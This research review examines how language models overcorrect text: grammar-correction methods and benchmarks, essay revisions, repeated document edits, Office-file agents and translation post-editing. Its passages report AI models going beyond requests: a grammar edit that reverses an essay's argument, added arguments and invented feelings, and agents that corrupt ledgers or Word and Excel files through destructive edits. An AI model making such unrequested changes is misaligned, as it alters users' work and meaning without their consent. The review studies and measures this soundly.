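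| Training data | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sentences with errors | 60.7 | 58.8 | 60.3 |
| Original data | 69.0 | 57.1 | 66.2 |
| Extra correct sentences | 71.4 | 53.4 | 66.9 |

For every 100 needed corrections, restoring the correct sentences led the model to make 12 fewer wrong edits and only 2 fewer right ones. Adding more correct sentences helped much less, with 4 fewer wrong edits and 4 fewer right ones.

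Staruch and colleagues then separated the two kinds of example. In the last stage of training, the model saw only sentences with errors and afterwards only correct ones. The learning rate, which sets how far each example shifts the model, controls how strongly that final lesson takes hold. Their scores on the BEA-2019 development set show the effect:

| Learning rate for correct sentences (× 10⁻⁷) | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
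|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.9 | 58.2 | 64.2 |
| 2 | 69.3 | 56.1 | 66.2 |
| 3 | 73.6 | 48.7 | 66.8 |
| 4 | 77.5 | 40.2 | 65.3 |
| 5 | 79.7 | 24.8 | 55.3 |

Only about 29% of the edits that disappear between the first two rows of the table were right, so little is lost by withholding them. Between rates of 3 and 5, about 68% of the edits that disappear were right, and recall halves. That is a serious loss by F0.5 but would be a gain by the 80% threshold, although the true share is higher than 68% because the reference omits some valid corrections. A developer could reasonably choose different rows for a classroom and for a legal publisher. Staruch and colleagues warn that the rate needs extensive tuning for any new model or dataset.

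With a rate of 3 and some extra correct sentences in an earlier stage, the model reached 79.9% precision and 68.9% recall on the BEA-2019 test set. A 27-billion-parameter version with the same settings reached 82.3% precision and 67.0% recall, with an F0.5 of 78.7. Training used about 63,000 sentence pairs and took two to three hours on two or four high-end graphics processors. The larger model did slightly worse than the smaller one on CoNLL-2014, and Staruch and colleagues suspect that the learning rate made it too cautious.

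### Rewarding individual edits

Ordinary training shows a model one right answer. Preference training shows it two answers and teaches it to favour the better one. A common version, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that the better answer wins at

1 / (1 + e^−(r_better − r_worse)).

Training pushes this probability towards 1. But in grammar correction, the two answers are usually almost identical. For "He go to school every day", the better answer might be "He goes to school every day" and the worse one "He attends school every day". A single score for each sentence does not show that they differ only in "goes to" and "attends".

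Edit-level preference optimization puts more of the training signal on the words that changed. Liang and colleagues introduced a version for language models in 2025, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with it scored 75.9 on the BEA-2019 test set, with 78% precision and 68% recall. Goto and colleagues found that a Llama 2 model of the same size, trained the same way, gained much less from voting. Voting lowered its F0.5 from 43.6 to 43.4 on website text and raised it by only 1.3 points on BEA-2019.

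Later work on this approach uses learned rewards. In *Edit-Aware Reward Modeling for Chinese Grammatical Error Correction*, Li and Wan (2026) trained a separate model to score corrections by comparing both whole sentences and individual words, with more weight on edited words. Using its scores as rewards in reinforcement learning worked better than using rewards computed from fixed rules, and the method beat the previous best results on two Chinese test sets by 5.4 and 1.8 points. The scoring model can also choose among finished answers, and picking the best of 16 raised the score on one of the test sets from 61.3 to 65.0.

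### Provoking overcorrection and then repairing it

In *Leveraging What's Overfixed*, Park, Do and Lee (2025) started from the opposite problem, that small correctors trained for the task are precise but miss many errors. Their method, PoCO, makes a large model overcorrect on purpose and then has a small model undo the bad edits.

For the first step, they took a GPT-3.5 prompt that asked for the sentence structure to be preserved as far as possible and replaced that request with "find as many errors as you can". On the BEA-2019 development set, recall rose from 51.7% to 54.8%, while precision fell from 52.8% to 48.2%.

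The small model, a 770-million-parameter T5, then receives both the original and the overcorrected sentence. Park and colleagues trained it on two targets for each pair. Suppose the original is "Last year he visit many country and enjoyed them", and GPT-3.5 returns "Last year he visited many country and loved them". The ordinary target is the expert's correction, "Last year he visited many countries and enjoyed them". The other, which they call the recovered target, keeps only the GPT-3.5 changes that the expert also made, giving "Last year he visited many country and enjoyed them". It still contains the error "many country" because it is meant to teach the model to restore "enjoyed" without adding corrections of its own.

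| BEA-2019 test set | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, told to overcorrect | 51.9 | 69.4 | 54.6 |
| Repair trained on expert corrections only | 73.9 | 69.7 | 73.0 |
| Repair trained on recovered targets only | 78.2 | 63.4 | 74.7 |
| Repair trained on a mixture | 78.0 | 67.8 | 75.7 |

The mixture removed most of the wrong edits while lowering recall by less than two points. Much of the improvement came from the small model, which had already been trained to correct grammar on a large collection of learners' sentences and could supply corrections of its own. Park and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4-Turbo to repair the overcorrected sentence, giving them a cautious correction from a small model and marks showing where each version differed from the original. Recall rose again, but precision fell, and the final scores were worse than before the repair.

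PoCO did less well on CoNLL-2014, where it scored 65.1, below several small correctors that use no large model. Staruch and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model also beats PoCO on BEA-2019 in both precision and recall, without calling GPT-3.5 for every sentence as PoCO does.

### Error lists and batches of sentences

By September 2026, the strongest commercial models could nearly match these trained systems with instructions alone. Karpo and Chernodub tried a more concrete version of the instruction to make minimal edits. They added ERRANT's list of 25 error types, such as wrong prepositions and subject–verb disagreement, with an example of each, and told the models to focus on those.

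The list helped less than they had hoped. Adding it to a prompt that already contained worked examples improved only two of the seven models they tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1-Pro. Opus's score on the BEA-2019 development set rose from 58.8 to 59.3. One possible reason is that the list includes wrong choices of adjective, noun and verb (for example, "big" changed to "wide"), which could encourage a model to replace words that were fine.

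Batching had a more consistent effect, with models editing less as the batches grew. Karpo and Chernodub put between 1 and 120 unrelated sentences into a single request, mainly expecting to save time and money. Qwen3-8B left 44% of sentences unchanged when given one at a time and 81% when given 120 together. For Gemini 3.1-Pro, the share rose from 34% to 51%.

Much of this was over-abstention. About two-thirds of the sentences in that collection contain an error, so a model that leaves 81% of all the sentences untouched must be missing at least 70% of those that need correcting. Gemini must have missed at least a quarter of them in the largest batches. F0.5 was highest at moderate batch sizes, around 15 sentences for the three strongest models and 5 for Qwen.

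Karpo and Chernodub suggest that a longer input spreads the model's attention thinner, leaving enough for obvious errors but not for style. They did not test this inside a model. They also propose padding a single sentence with others and discarding the corrections to the added sentences, so that a user with only one sentence to check would still get the benefit of a batch.

In the last step, they had Claude Opus 4.6 revise the prompt one change at a time, under a researcher's guidance. They kept a change only if it raised F0.5 on the development set and affected the intended type of error. The final prompt for Google's models replaced the 25 types with a short list of things to fix and things to leave alone. It includes the warning that "every unnecessary edit is a mistake", and one of its five examples needs no correction. With this prompt and batches of 15, Gemini 3.1-Pro scored 78.3 on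 the BEA-2019 test set, just below the 78.7 of Staruch and colleagues' larger model, and both had a precision of 82.3%.

A prompt that suits one model can make another correct far fewer errors. When Karpo and Chernodub gave the same prompt to Qwen3-8B, its recall on the development set fell to 7%, from 30% with their starting prompt. Even for the same model, the gains did not always carry over to other essays, and the revised prompts slightly lowered the CoNLL-2014 scores of GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

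Breaking the task into steps can also keep a model focused on actual errors. Chang and Zhu, in *A Chunk-based Chain of Thought Prompting Method for Mitigating Over-Correction*, have the model name the types of error in a Chinese sentence, divide the sentence into chunks, and match each error to a chunk before correcting anything. One example sentence says that the writer's father works in Xiamen, is called Li Hua, "so" is often not at home. Direct correction moved the father's name to the front and rebuilt the sentence around it, while the step-by-step method only replaced "so" with "he". The method improved F0.5 on all of their test sets.

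### Comparing recall, data and cost

Precision and recall together show how many correct edits each method gave up to avoid wrong ones. The table gives approximate numbers per 100 needed corrections on BEA-2019 essays.

| Method | Right edits lost | Wrong edits avoided | Labelled text | Extra cost per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECToR's settings (Omelianchuk and colleagues) | 9 | 21 | Development set for tuning | None |
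| Voting with Qwen3-8B (Goto and colleagues) | 9 | 33 | Four examples and a development set | Eight answers instead of one |
| Training with correct sentences (Staruch and colleagues) | 9 | 20 | About 63,000 sentence pairs | None |
| PoCO (Park and colleagues) | 2 | 45 | Over 28 million words and word pieces | A call to GPT-3.5 |
| Revised prompt and batches, Gemini 3.1-Pro (Karpo and Chernodub) | 8 | 51 | A few examples and a development set | A longer prompt, shared by 15 sentences |

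The rows do not form a ranking because their starting points differ. PoCO's reduction in wrong edits is large partly because its first step deliberately creates them. Gemini's figures compare the final prompt with a basic one containing only an instruction to fix errors. Staruch and colleagues started with a model that had already learned the task from sentences with errors, so there were fewer wrong edits to remove.

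Someone who can only use a model through a paid service has little reason to start with voting. On the BEA-2019 test set, Karpo and Chernodub's revised prompt for Qwen3-8B, with batches of five, scored 68.8, and Goto and colleagues' eight votes with the same model scored 68.7. Voting makes more sense when no good prompt is available, for instance in a language where nobody has tuned one. Training suits an organisation that corrects a lot of similar text and can run its own model, since the cost of training is spread over many corrections.

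Most of these results come from learners' essays, but Goto and colleagues also tested several systems trained for grammar correction on website text. The most precise, a later version of GECToR, found 28% of the errors, and only 56% of its edits matched the reference. Some of its other edits may have been acceptable, since annotators often disagreed about that text. But until a corrector does much better than this on mostly correct text, showing its edits as suggestions is safer than applying them automatically.

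## Essays and office documents: what changes beyond the request

An unnecessary edit to one sentence usually affects only that sentence. But an assistant that revises a whole essay can change the writer's argument, and one that edits the same file many times can gradually corrupt its contents.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examines whole essays from a collection that predates ChatGPT. In 2021, 86 university students wrote opinion pieces for or against self-driving cars, then revised them after an expert commented on each draft. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

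Each model received five instructions. Three invite large changes by asking the model to revise the essay, expand on its ideas, or finish it from the first paragraph alone. The other two, which the paper calls "grammar" and "minimal", sound more restrained. The grammar prompt is "Revise this essay for grammar". The paper describes the minimal prompt as a request for necessary corrections only, but the wording in its appendix is "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". A model that reworded every sentence would have followed this prompt, so the "minimal" results are not evidence about minimal edits.

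### How far the essays moved

The main measure uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. Abdulhai and colleagues computed an embedding for every draft and reduced it to two numbers, which place the draft on a flat map. An arrow from a first draft to its revision shows how far the essay moved and in which direction.

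The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions. When the models received the expert's comments along with the instruction, their arrows were longer and mostly pointed the same way, towards a part of the map that contained no student essays. The paper also gives a single figure for the size of each model's shift under each instruction:

| Instruction | Expert's comments included | Embedding model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
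|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | No | Gemini | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| Grammar | Yes | Gemini | 0.033 | 0.042 |
| Grammar | No | MiniLM | 0.039 | 0.051 |
| "Minimal" | No | MiniLM | 0.347 | 0.240 |
| "Minimal" | Yes | MiniLM | 0.312 | 0.294 |
| Expand | Yes | MiniLM | 0.354 | 0.383 |

The two embedding models have different scales, so only rows that use the same model can be compared. On MiniLM's scale, the "minimal" prompt moved the essays about five to nine times as far as the grammar prompt did. With the expert's comments, the "minimal" prompt moved the essays almost as far as the request to expand them did, which is unsurprising because it asks for a rewrite.

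Adding the expert's comments roughly tripled the shift that the grammar prompt produced. (The titles and captions of these charts disagree about which results include comments. The table follows the titles because the word-class charts, whose titles and captions agree, also show much smaller changes without comments.) This matters for the paper's main claim that models change an essay's meaning significantly even when the user asks only for grammar edits. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so they conflicted with the grammar prompt, and some of the model's changes to the argument were attempts to follow them. Without the comments, the grammar revisions stayed close to the originals.

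The students' second drafts are also a poor standard for judging grammar correction, because the students were responding to the same comments. One student was wary of self-driving cars in the first draft but firmly opposed them in the second, adding arguments about lost jobs and inattentive passengers. Revisions like this produced short arrows, perhaps because the students kept most of their original sentences.

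### An edit that reversed the argument

Another student ended an essay by saying that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. The sentence had no grammatical errors. Abdulhai and colleagues asked Claude Haiku for a grammar edit, and it changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America is not ready, which the new reason doesn't support. It also removed "perhaps", much as the paraphrase of the radiology report dropped "possibly".

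The paper prints several essays in full. In one, a student argues that self-driving cars are dangerous and expensive. The draft's plainest error is a sentence that begins with a lower-case letter. GPT-5 mini's grammar revision went much further:

- It changed the opening, in which not having to pay attention while driving "is cool", so that it "sounds appealing".
- It added a new argument that AI copes badly with weather and sudden obstacles.
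- It called Washington, D.C. a state, which the student had not done.
- It weakened the conclusion. The student thought the cars would do society more harm than good, while the revision limited this to the near term and recommended further testing.

Given the "minimal" prompt, GPT-5 mini added a feeling that a student had not expressed. The student had described a crash that injured some of a roommate's friends, and the model wrote that the accident "has haunted me".

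The loss of the writer's voice also appears in word counts. Under the "minimal" prompt, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns than the original drafts. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5%. Fewer pronouns usually means fewer uses of "I" and "we", which makes a personal essay read more like a report.

An embedding is a poor way to detect a reversed argument. It represents the whole essay as a single point, so swapping "perks" and "cons" in one sentence may barely move it, while a more formal style can move it a long way even if the argument stays the same. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) compared generic similarity measures with programs written to check the contents of each type of document, using thousands of documents that models had edited.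 Embeddings tended to give high scores to documents with serious errors, because the text still looked much like the original. Among documents close to their original length, where a similarity score cannot rely on missing text to detect errors, one embedding model had a rank correlation of only about 0.40 with the detailed checks, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation for GPT 5.4, used as a judge, was 0.47.

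The size of a shift therefore does not prove whether the meaning changed, even for the small shifts under the grammar prompt. The printed essays are better evidence of harm, but Abdulhai and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so the essays do not show how often harm happens. All three models were also small, cheap versions from their families, and the strongest models may stay closer to what was requested.

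Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly selected 55 people to have access to GPT-4o mini, and 27 of those relied on it heavily. Compared with the 45 people who had no AI, the heavy users wrote essays that were 69% more likely to take a neutral position. They also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. People who used the model lightly, for instance to look things up, wrote essays much like those of people without it. Participants chose how much to use the model, so part of the difference may come from who chose to rely on it. The heavy users also had the model write text for them, which is different from having it correct a finished essay.

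### Damage that builds up over repeated edits

Laban and colleagues' benchmark, DELEGATE-52, tests whether a document's contents survive a long series of edits. It uses real documents, including ledgers, recipes, subtitles and sheet music, from 52 professional fields. Writing a correct answer for every edit would require experts in all 52 fields, so the benchmark instead pairs each edit with its inverse.

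One of the documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. A model splits the ledger into files by type of expense. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger. Laban and colleagues call this pair of edits a round trip. Their main test chains ten round trips, or 20 interactions, and each round trip starts from the previous one's output.

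The reconstruction score compares the result with the original. If s is the original document and ŝ is the version after k interactions, the score is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ),

where sim is a measure of similarity designed for that type of document, here on a scale from 0 to 100. For a recipe, a program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g does not, and neither does listing the ingredients in a different order. Suppose that errors in the ingredients reduce that part of the score by a quarter and everything else comes back intact. The recipe would then score 0.4 × 75 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × 100, or 90.

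Laban and colleagues tested 19 models, whose average score after 20 interactions was about 50. These are the results for the best three and three others:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a critical failure by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
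| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

A critical failure is a round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points. These failures account for more than 80% of the total loss for each of the top three models. The averages therefore make the decline look steadier than it was for most documents. Half of the Opus runs had no critical failure, while others lost a large part of the document in one step.

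The failures also seem to cluster in particular documents or tasks. Opus had a critical failure in the first round trip in 13.7% of runs. If every round trip carried the same independent risk, 77% of runs would have had one after ten round trips (1 − 0.863¹⁰), but only 50% did. This may be partly because most documents come with fewer than ten tasks, so the later round trips repeat earlier ones. Either way, a user whose first few edits went well has some reason to trust similar edits to the same document, but little reason to trust edits to a different kind of file. Early results also didn't reliably predict which model would do better later. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two interactions and 16 points apart after 20.

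Scores were lower for longer documents. After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 59.9 on documents of 10,000 tokens. The main test also includes documents on the same topic that the model does not need, and removing them raised GPT 5.4's score from 71.5 to 77.8. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT 5.4's score fell below 60 and was still declining.

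The weaker models mostly lost content, while the strongest ones mostly kept it but introduced errors. A reviewer may notice a missing section, but an altered amount in a ledger looks just like a correct one. Comparing each new version only with the previous one may not be enough, because an error missed once will appear in both versions the next time. Comparing the latest version with the original is safer when the parts in question should not have changed.

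### Damage is not the same as unnecessary editing

The tasks in DELEGATE-52 require large transformations, so the score measures damage to content rather than unnecessary edits as such. If an expense ends up with the wrong amount after a split and a merge, the model may have changed an entry it should have copied, or made a mistake in the requested reorganisation. The score does not separate these two causes or show which half of the round trip went wrong.

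It also misses many edits that count as overcorrection in grammar correction. Laban and colleagues designed it to ignore changes in presentation that leave the content the same, so a model could make needless but harmless changes and still get a perfect score.

A model that ignored its instructions and changed nothing would score a perfect 100, so Laban and colleagues checked whether the models were attempting the edits. GPT 5.4 classified more than 12,000 steps and judged that the models had at least partly carried out the instruction in 94% of them. In about 17% of all steps, the attempt was only partial. Partial edits are usually easier to reverse, so the published scores may be slightly too high.

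### Why basic tools did not help, and why Python was different

Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and all four did worse than they had without them. GPT 5.4's score after 20 interactions fell from 71.5 to 68.3, and the average loss was about 6 points. The tools should have helped, because a short program can change one line and leave the others alone, while a model without tools has to rewrite the whole document and can make a mistake in any line it copies.

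They suggest two reasons. Using tools made the models process two to five times as much input, and models tend to be less reliable with long inputs. The tasks also needed judgement about the text, such as deciding which category an expense belongs to, so a short program could seldom do the whole job. The models often rewrote the file themselves instead, losing the main advantage of having tools. GPT 4.1 used code for only 10% of its edits, while GPT 5.4 used it for 45%, and having tools hurt its performance much less.

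Python code was the only type of document that most models could edit repeatedly without harm. Seventeen of the 19 models still scored at least 98 after 20 interactions, the score at which Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for delegated work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached that score in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models did better with programming and other highly structured formats. Laban and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that models are strongest where a computer can check the answers, which makes training easier, but they did not test this explanation directly. The result is also weak evidence about over-editing, because a model can preserve everything a program does and still change more code than a fix requires.

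After the paper attracted attention, the three researchers published *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Microsoft Research, 2026). The post describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and says that its simple tools do not represent commercial systems, which can add checks after each step and software designed for a particular type of file. This is plausible, but the post gives no measurements of such systems. The models also improved quickly. In the tests by Laban and colleagues, the score after 20 interactions rose from 14.7 for the November 2024 version of GPT 4o to 71.5 for the March 2026 version of GPT 5.4.

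### Keeping the rest of an Office file intact

Two later benchmarks test newer models on Office files and check directly whether the rest of the file stays intact. *DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sets 210 tasks in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. A program checks whether each finished file contains the requested change and preserves specified parts outside the request, such as other worksheets or protected styles. The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, passed 67% of the tasks.

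Results in this test depended heavily on the choice of tools. GPT-5.5 passed 14% of the tasks when it was limited to a fixed set of document functions, and 65% when it could write and run its own scripts in Codex without extra guidance on file formats. This is consistent with the result from DELEGATE-52, where the alternative to using tools was to write out a plain-text document directly. A model cannot easily do that with a Word or Excel file, which contains formulas, styles and links as well as text.

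Those hidden parts are easy to damage. Jiang and colleagues list "destructive editing" among the three main causes of failure, along with losing track of the document's overall state and accepting results that only look right. In destructive editing, a model flattens a structured object into plain text or breaks a formula or table. The page may look the same afterwards, and the user finds out only when a total stops updating. A task also fails if the requested change is wrong, so GPT-5.5's 33% failure rate doesn't measure how often it made unrequested changes.

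*WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring that rate. Its benchmark has 642 editing tasks in Microsoft Word. Most consist of a single command, such as making one word bold, and 96 combine several. Each task has a list of checks, and the finished document must pass all of them. For a change of font, the checks can include whether the right words changed, whether other text kept its wording and formatting, and whether the number of paragraphs stayed the same.

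Opus 5, running in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, passed 87% of the tasks. Three people who did the same tasks in Word averaged 83%. The other seven AI systems passed between 45% and 67%. All eight systems did worse on tasks that combined several edits. Opus 5 dropped only from 88% to 84%, while GLM-5.2 dropped from 58% to 40%.

Park and colleagues examined why Opus 5 failed 83 tasks. In 24 of them it produced no document. They sorted the other 59 by the main fault:

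| Fault in the finished document | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Right object, wrong setting | 23 |
| Wrong underlying structure | 20 |
| Missing element | 7 |
| Change made in the wrong place | 4 |
| Wrong content | 4 |
| Change that nobody requested | 1 |

Opus 5 made changes in the wrong place or unrequested changes in five of the 618 documents it produced (0.8%). When the instruction names one command and one target, a strong agent seems to leave the rest of the document alone almost every time. Opus 5's usual mistake was carrying out the request incorrectly, such as by choosing the wrong footnote number style.

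The true rate of unrequested changes could be somewhat higher. Park and colleagues gave each failed task only one label, so a task with an unrequested change may have been labeled with a more prominent fault instead. The checks also cover only the properties that seemed relevant to each command, so a change to anything else would go unnoticed.

A check that flags every difference can reject acceptable edits. Park and colleagues tried Word's document-comparison feature on 258 edited files that three people had judged. It rejected 100 of the 167 files that most of the judges had accepted, partly because it reports any edited SmartArt diagram as one deletion and one insertion. Park and colleagues' own checks rejected 28 of those 167. Comparing images of the pages, with a similarity threshold of 0.99, was too lenient and accepted 41 of the 91 files that most of the judges had rejected.

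The test documents were also simple. Park and colleagues built them to contain only what each task needed, and each task started from a fresh copy. A long contract with cross-references, tracked changes and several authors has many more things an agent could disturb, and an error from one edit would still be there when the next began.

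## Machine translation: correcting drafts that may need no correction

Unlike an editor of essays, a system that corrects a translation can check the draft against the original text. In automatic post-editing, one system translates a text, and a second system uses both the source and the draft to produce a corrected version. A related technique, quality estimation, predicts how good a translation is without comparing it to a human reference translation. Developers can use that prediction to decide whether the second system should edit a draft at all.

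### Why doing nothing became hard to beat

Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, describe how post-editors have struggled each time translation software improved. Neural post-editors could improve the drafts of older statistical systems, but they struggled once the drafts were neural too. Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Confident but Wrong*, note that no entry in the 2023 post-editing competition improved on the English–Marathi drafts. Large language models did improve neural drafts in 2024, but post-editors struggled again in 2025, when most of the drafts came from language models. Better drafts make the do-nothing baseline harder to beat because they leave a post-editor fewer errors to repair and more correct sentences to spoil.

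### The WMT25 error-correction task

In one of its yearly competitions, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT, 2025) asked entrants to correct machine translations with as few changes as possible. Each item contained a source text, a draft translation, a quality score and a list of marked errors labelled major or minor. In the sample item, the English is "Come on, Tenuk, you've shapeshifted into a Thraki before!" The Icelandic draft has a score of 41, with a major error marked in the words for "Come on, Tenuk" and a minor one in the words for the shapeshifting.

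The test set had 6,000 drafts, 1,000 each in Chinese, Czech, Icelandic, Japanese, Russian and Ukrainian, all translated from English. The main measure was the gain in COMET, here a version called COMETKiwi that estimates quality from the source and the translation alone:

gain = COMET(source, corrected version) − COMET(source, draft).

The second measure, the gain-to-edit ratio, divides this by the amount of editing:

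gain-to-edit ratio = gain / TER(corrected version, draft).

The translation edit rate (TER) is the number of words someone would have to insert, delete, replace or move to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the text. Suppose a 20-word draft has a COMET score of 0.80. One system changes 2 words and raises the score to 0.82, so its edit rate is 0.10 and its ratio of COMET gain to edit rate is 0.02 / 0.10, or 0.20. Another changes 12 words and reaches a higher score, 0.83, but its ratio is lower, at 0.03 / 0.60, or 0.05.

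WMT had planned to include a baseline that makes no edits. Lavie and colleagues report two others, both using Google's Gemma 3 27B. One translated the source from scratch, and the other edited the draft with the help of automatic error marks. Doing nothing needs no test run, since its gain is zero by definition. Three participants submitted six entries:

| System | Method | COMET gain | Gain-to-edit ratio |
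|---|---|---|---|
| Surrey 1 | Chose among fresh translations and the draft | +0.020 | 0.016 |
| Phrase 1 | Improved fluency, reasoning through the corrections | +0.003 | 0.006 |
| Gemma baseline | Edited with error marks | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| Gemma baseline | Translated from scratch | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Do nothing | Returned the draft | 0 | Undefined |
| Pacifico | Explained the errors, then corrected them | −0.006 | −0.033 |
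| Phrase 3 | Corrected errors only | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| Phrase 2 | Improved fluency | −0.010 | −0.024 |
| Surrey 2 | Replaced only the marked words | −0.011 | −0.007 |

Four of the six entries scored worse than the unchanged drafts. Phrase 1 beat the unchanged drafts on average only because it gained 0.032 on Icelandic. It lost an average of about 0.002 across the other five languages. Five of the six entries improved the Icelandic drafts. Lavie and colleagues observe that post-editors generally gain more on weaker drafts.

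The gain-to-edit ratio works badly for systems that make the text worse. Phrase 2 lost more quality than Phrase 3 and made more changes, yet its ratio is slightly better, because dividing a loss by a larger amount of editing brings it closer to zero. The ratio is also undefined for a system that changes nothing. Surrey's ratios are hard to interpret because they imply more edits than there are words in the text, even for the method that replaced only marked words.

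### Fresh translations against small repairs

Both Surrey entries came from one researcher, Padmanabhan, who calls the winning method "Best MT Wins" in *Can QE-informed (Re)Translation lead to Error Correction?* (2025). Six small open models translated the English from scratch, each into the languages it supported. COMETKiwi then scored these translations and the original draft, and the program returned whichever scored highest. It kept the draft in 2,829 cases, about 47%.

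The method's gain could not fall below zero on any item, because the competition measured it with the same COMETKiwi model that Padmanabhan used to choose among the candidates, and the draft was always one of them. The score of +0.0201 is therefore weak evidence that readers would prefer the new translations. Padmanabhan acknowledges that there was no human evaluation and calls the method impractical because it has to generate so many full translations.

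One of the paper's examples suggests that the scores can mislead. The English text is a complaint about PlayStation controllers. The Chinese draft correctly renders the controller's "bumpers" as shoulder buttons, but the replacement calls them shock absorbers and turns the "face buttons" into buttons belonging to a human face. COMETKiwi gave the draft 0.7751 and the replacement 0.7797, so the program discarded the better wording.

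Other measures only modestly support the winner. It raised the drafts' scores on BLEURT, which compares a translation with a human reference, by an average of 0.010, but nearly all of this gain came from Icelandic. It slightly lowered their scores on chrF++, which counts words and short character sequences shared with the reference. The COMET gain is also small. Lavie and colleagues estimate that two translation systems must differ by about 0.048 on COMETKiwi for there to be an 80% chance that human ratings also differ significantly.

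Padmanabhan's other method, "Fill in the Blanks", was meant to keep edits minimal. It left drafts with a quality score of at least 0.90 unchanged. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it blanked out the more serious errors, or the minor ones if there were no others. At 0.50 or below, it blanked out every marked error. TowerPlus-9B, a 9-billion-parameter translation model, then filled the gaps. The result was a loss of 0.0108, with losses in all six languages.

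Some failures were crude. The small model returned one Japanese passage with the marker "__HEARTBREAK__" in the middle of a sentence and part of its instructions copied into the answer. It was also often editing drafts by much stronger models, since the drafts came from 38 systems, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.

Only the winning method checked its output before returning it, so the two results do not prove that rewriting is better than restraint. If Padmanabhan had scored each repaired draft against the original and kept the higher-scoring one, the minimal-edit method could not have lowered a draft's score either. The comparison does show that quality and restraint are separate aims. The winning method was restrained about which drafts it replaced, but when it replaced one, it did nothing to keep the good parts of the old wording. That may suit someone who only needs a readable translation,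 but it suits a company poorly if its lawyers have already approved the draft, because they would have to reread the whole passage.

### Quality estimation as a gate

Quality estimation can be used to decide whether to start post-editing, to show the editor which words to change, or to choose between the draft and the edited version at the end. WMT (2026) made the first of these uses a competition of its own. It no longer listed error correction among its tasks and replaced it with a yes-or-no judgment of whether each translation was free of errors and ready to publish without further human work.

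For this task, WMT (2026) counted a translation as error-free if human annotators gave it at least 85 points out of 100 and marked no errors in it. The organisers warned that this threshold depends on how annotators use the scale and does not carry over to other scores. *Pterodactyl* (2026) describes an entry whose developers responded to this warning by adjusting their prompts until small changes to the cut-off made little difference, instead of choosing the cut-off that worked best on older data. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) uses no adjustable cut-off for this decision. GPT-4.1-mini looks for errors in three passes, and the translation counts as error-free if none remain after the program merges the results.

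A gate can make two kinds of mistake, and developers usually worry more about letting errors through. *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026) describes a gate built on that principle:

| | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty translations the gate caught | 93.5% | 95.0% |
| Translations passed as error-free that really were | 90.7% | 93.0% |
| All decisions that were right | 52.2% | 64.9% |

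The accuracy in the last row is low because the gate held back many good translations. The figures imply that about a third of the Chinese–English translations contained an error, and that the gate passed only about 32% of the correct ones, compared with about 45% for English–German. This is a cautious choice if a human reviews everything the gate holds back. If those translations go to an automatic post-editor that tends to overcorrect, most of the correct translations are still exposed to unnecessary edits.

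### LangMark: when the draft is already good

*LangMark* (2025) tests post-editors on commercial work. The dataset has 206,983 short passages from the English marketing documents of Smartsheet, a software company, with translations into seven languages. A translation system customised for Smartsheet produced the drafts, and professional linguists corrected them. Many of the errors depend on context. For example, one German draft translated "pitch" as the word for tar in a text about a business presentation.

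Eight language models edited a held-out tenth of the passages. Each prompt included 20 similar passages with the linguists' final translations, and a note that the draft might need no changes. The scores below use chrF, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short character sequences a text shares with the linguist's version. The averages weight the seven languages equally.

| Model | Average chrF | Languages in which it beat the draft |
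|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81.6 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 81.2 | 4 |
| Draft unchanged | 81.1 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.0 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.8 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 79.3 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.0 | 0 |
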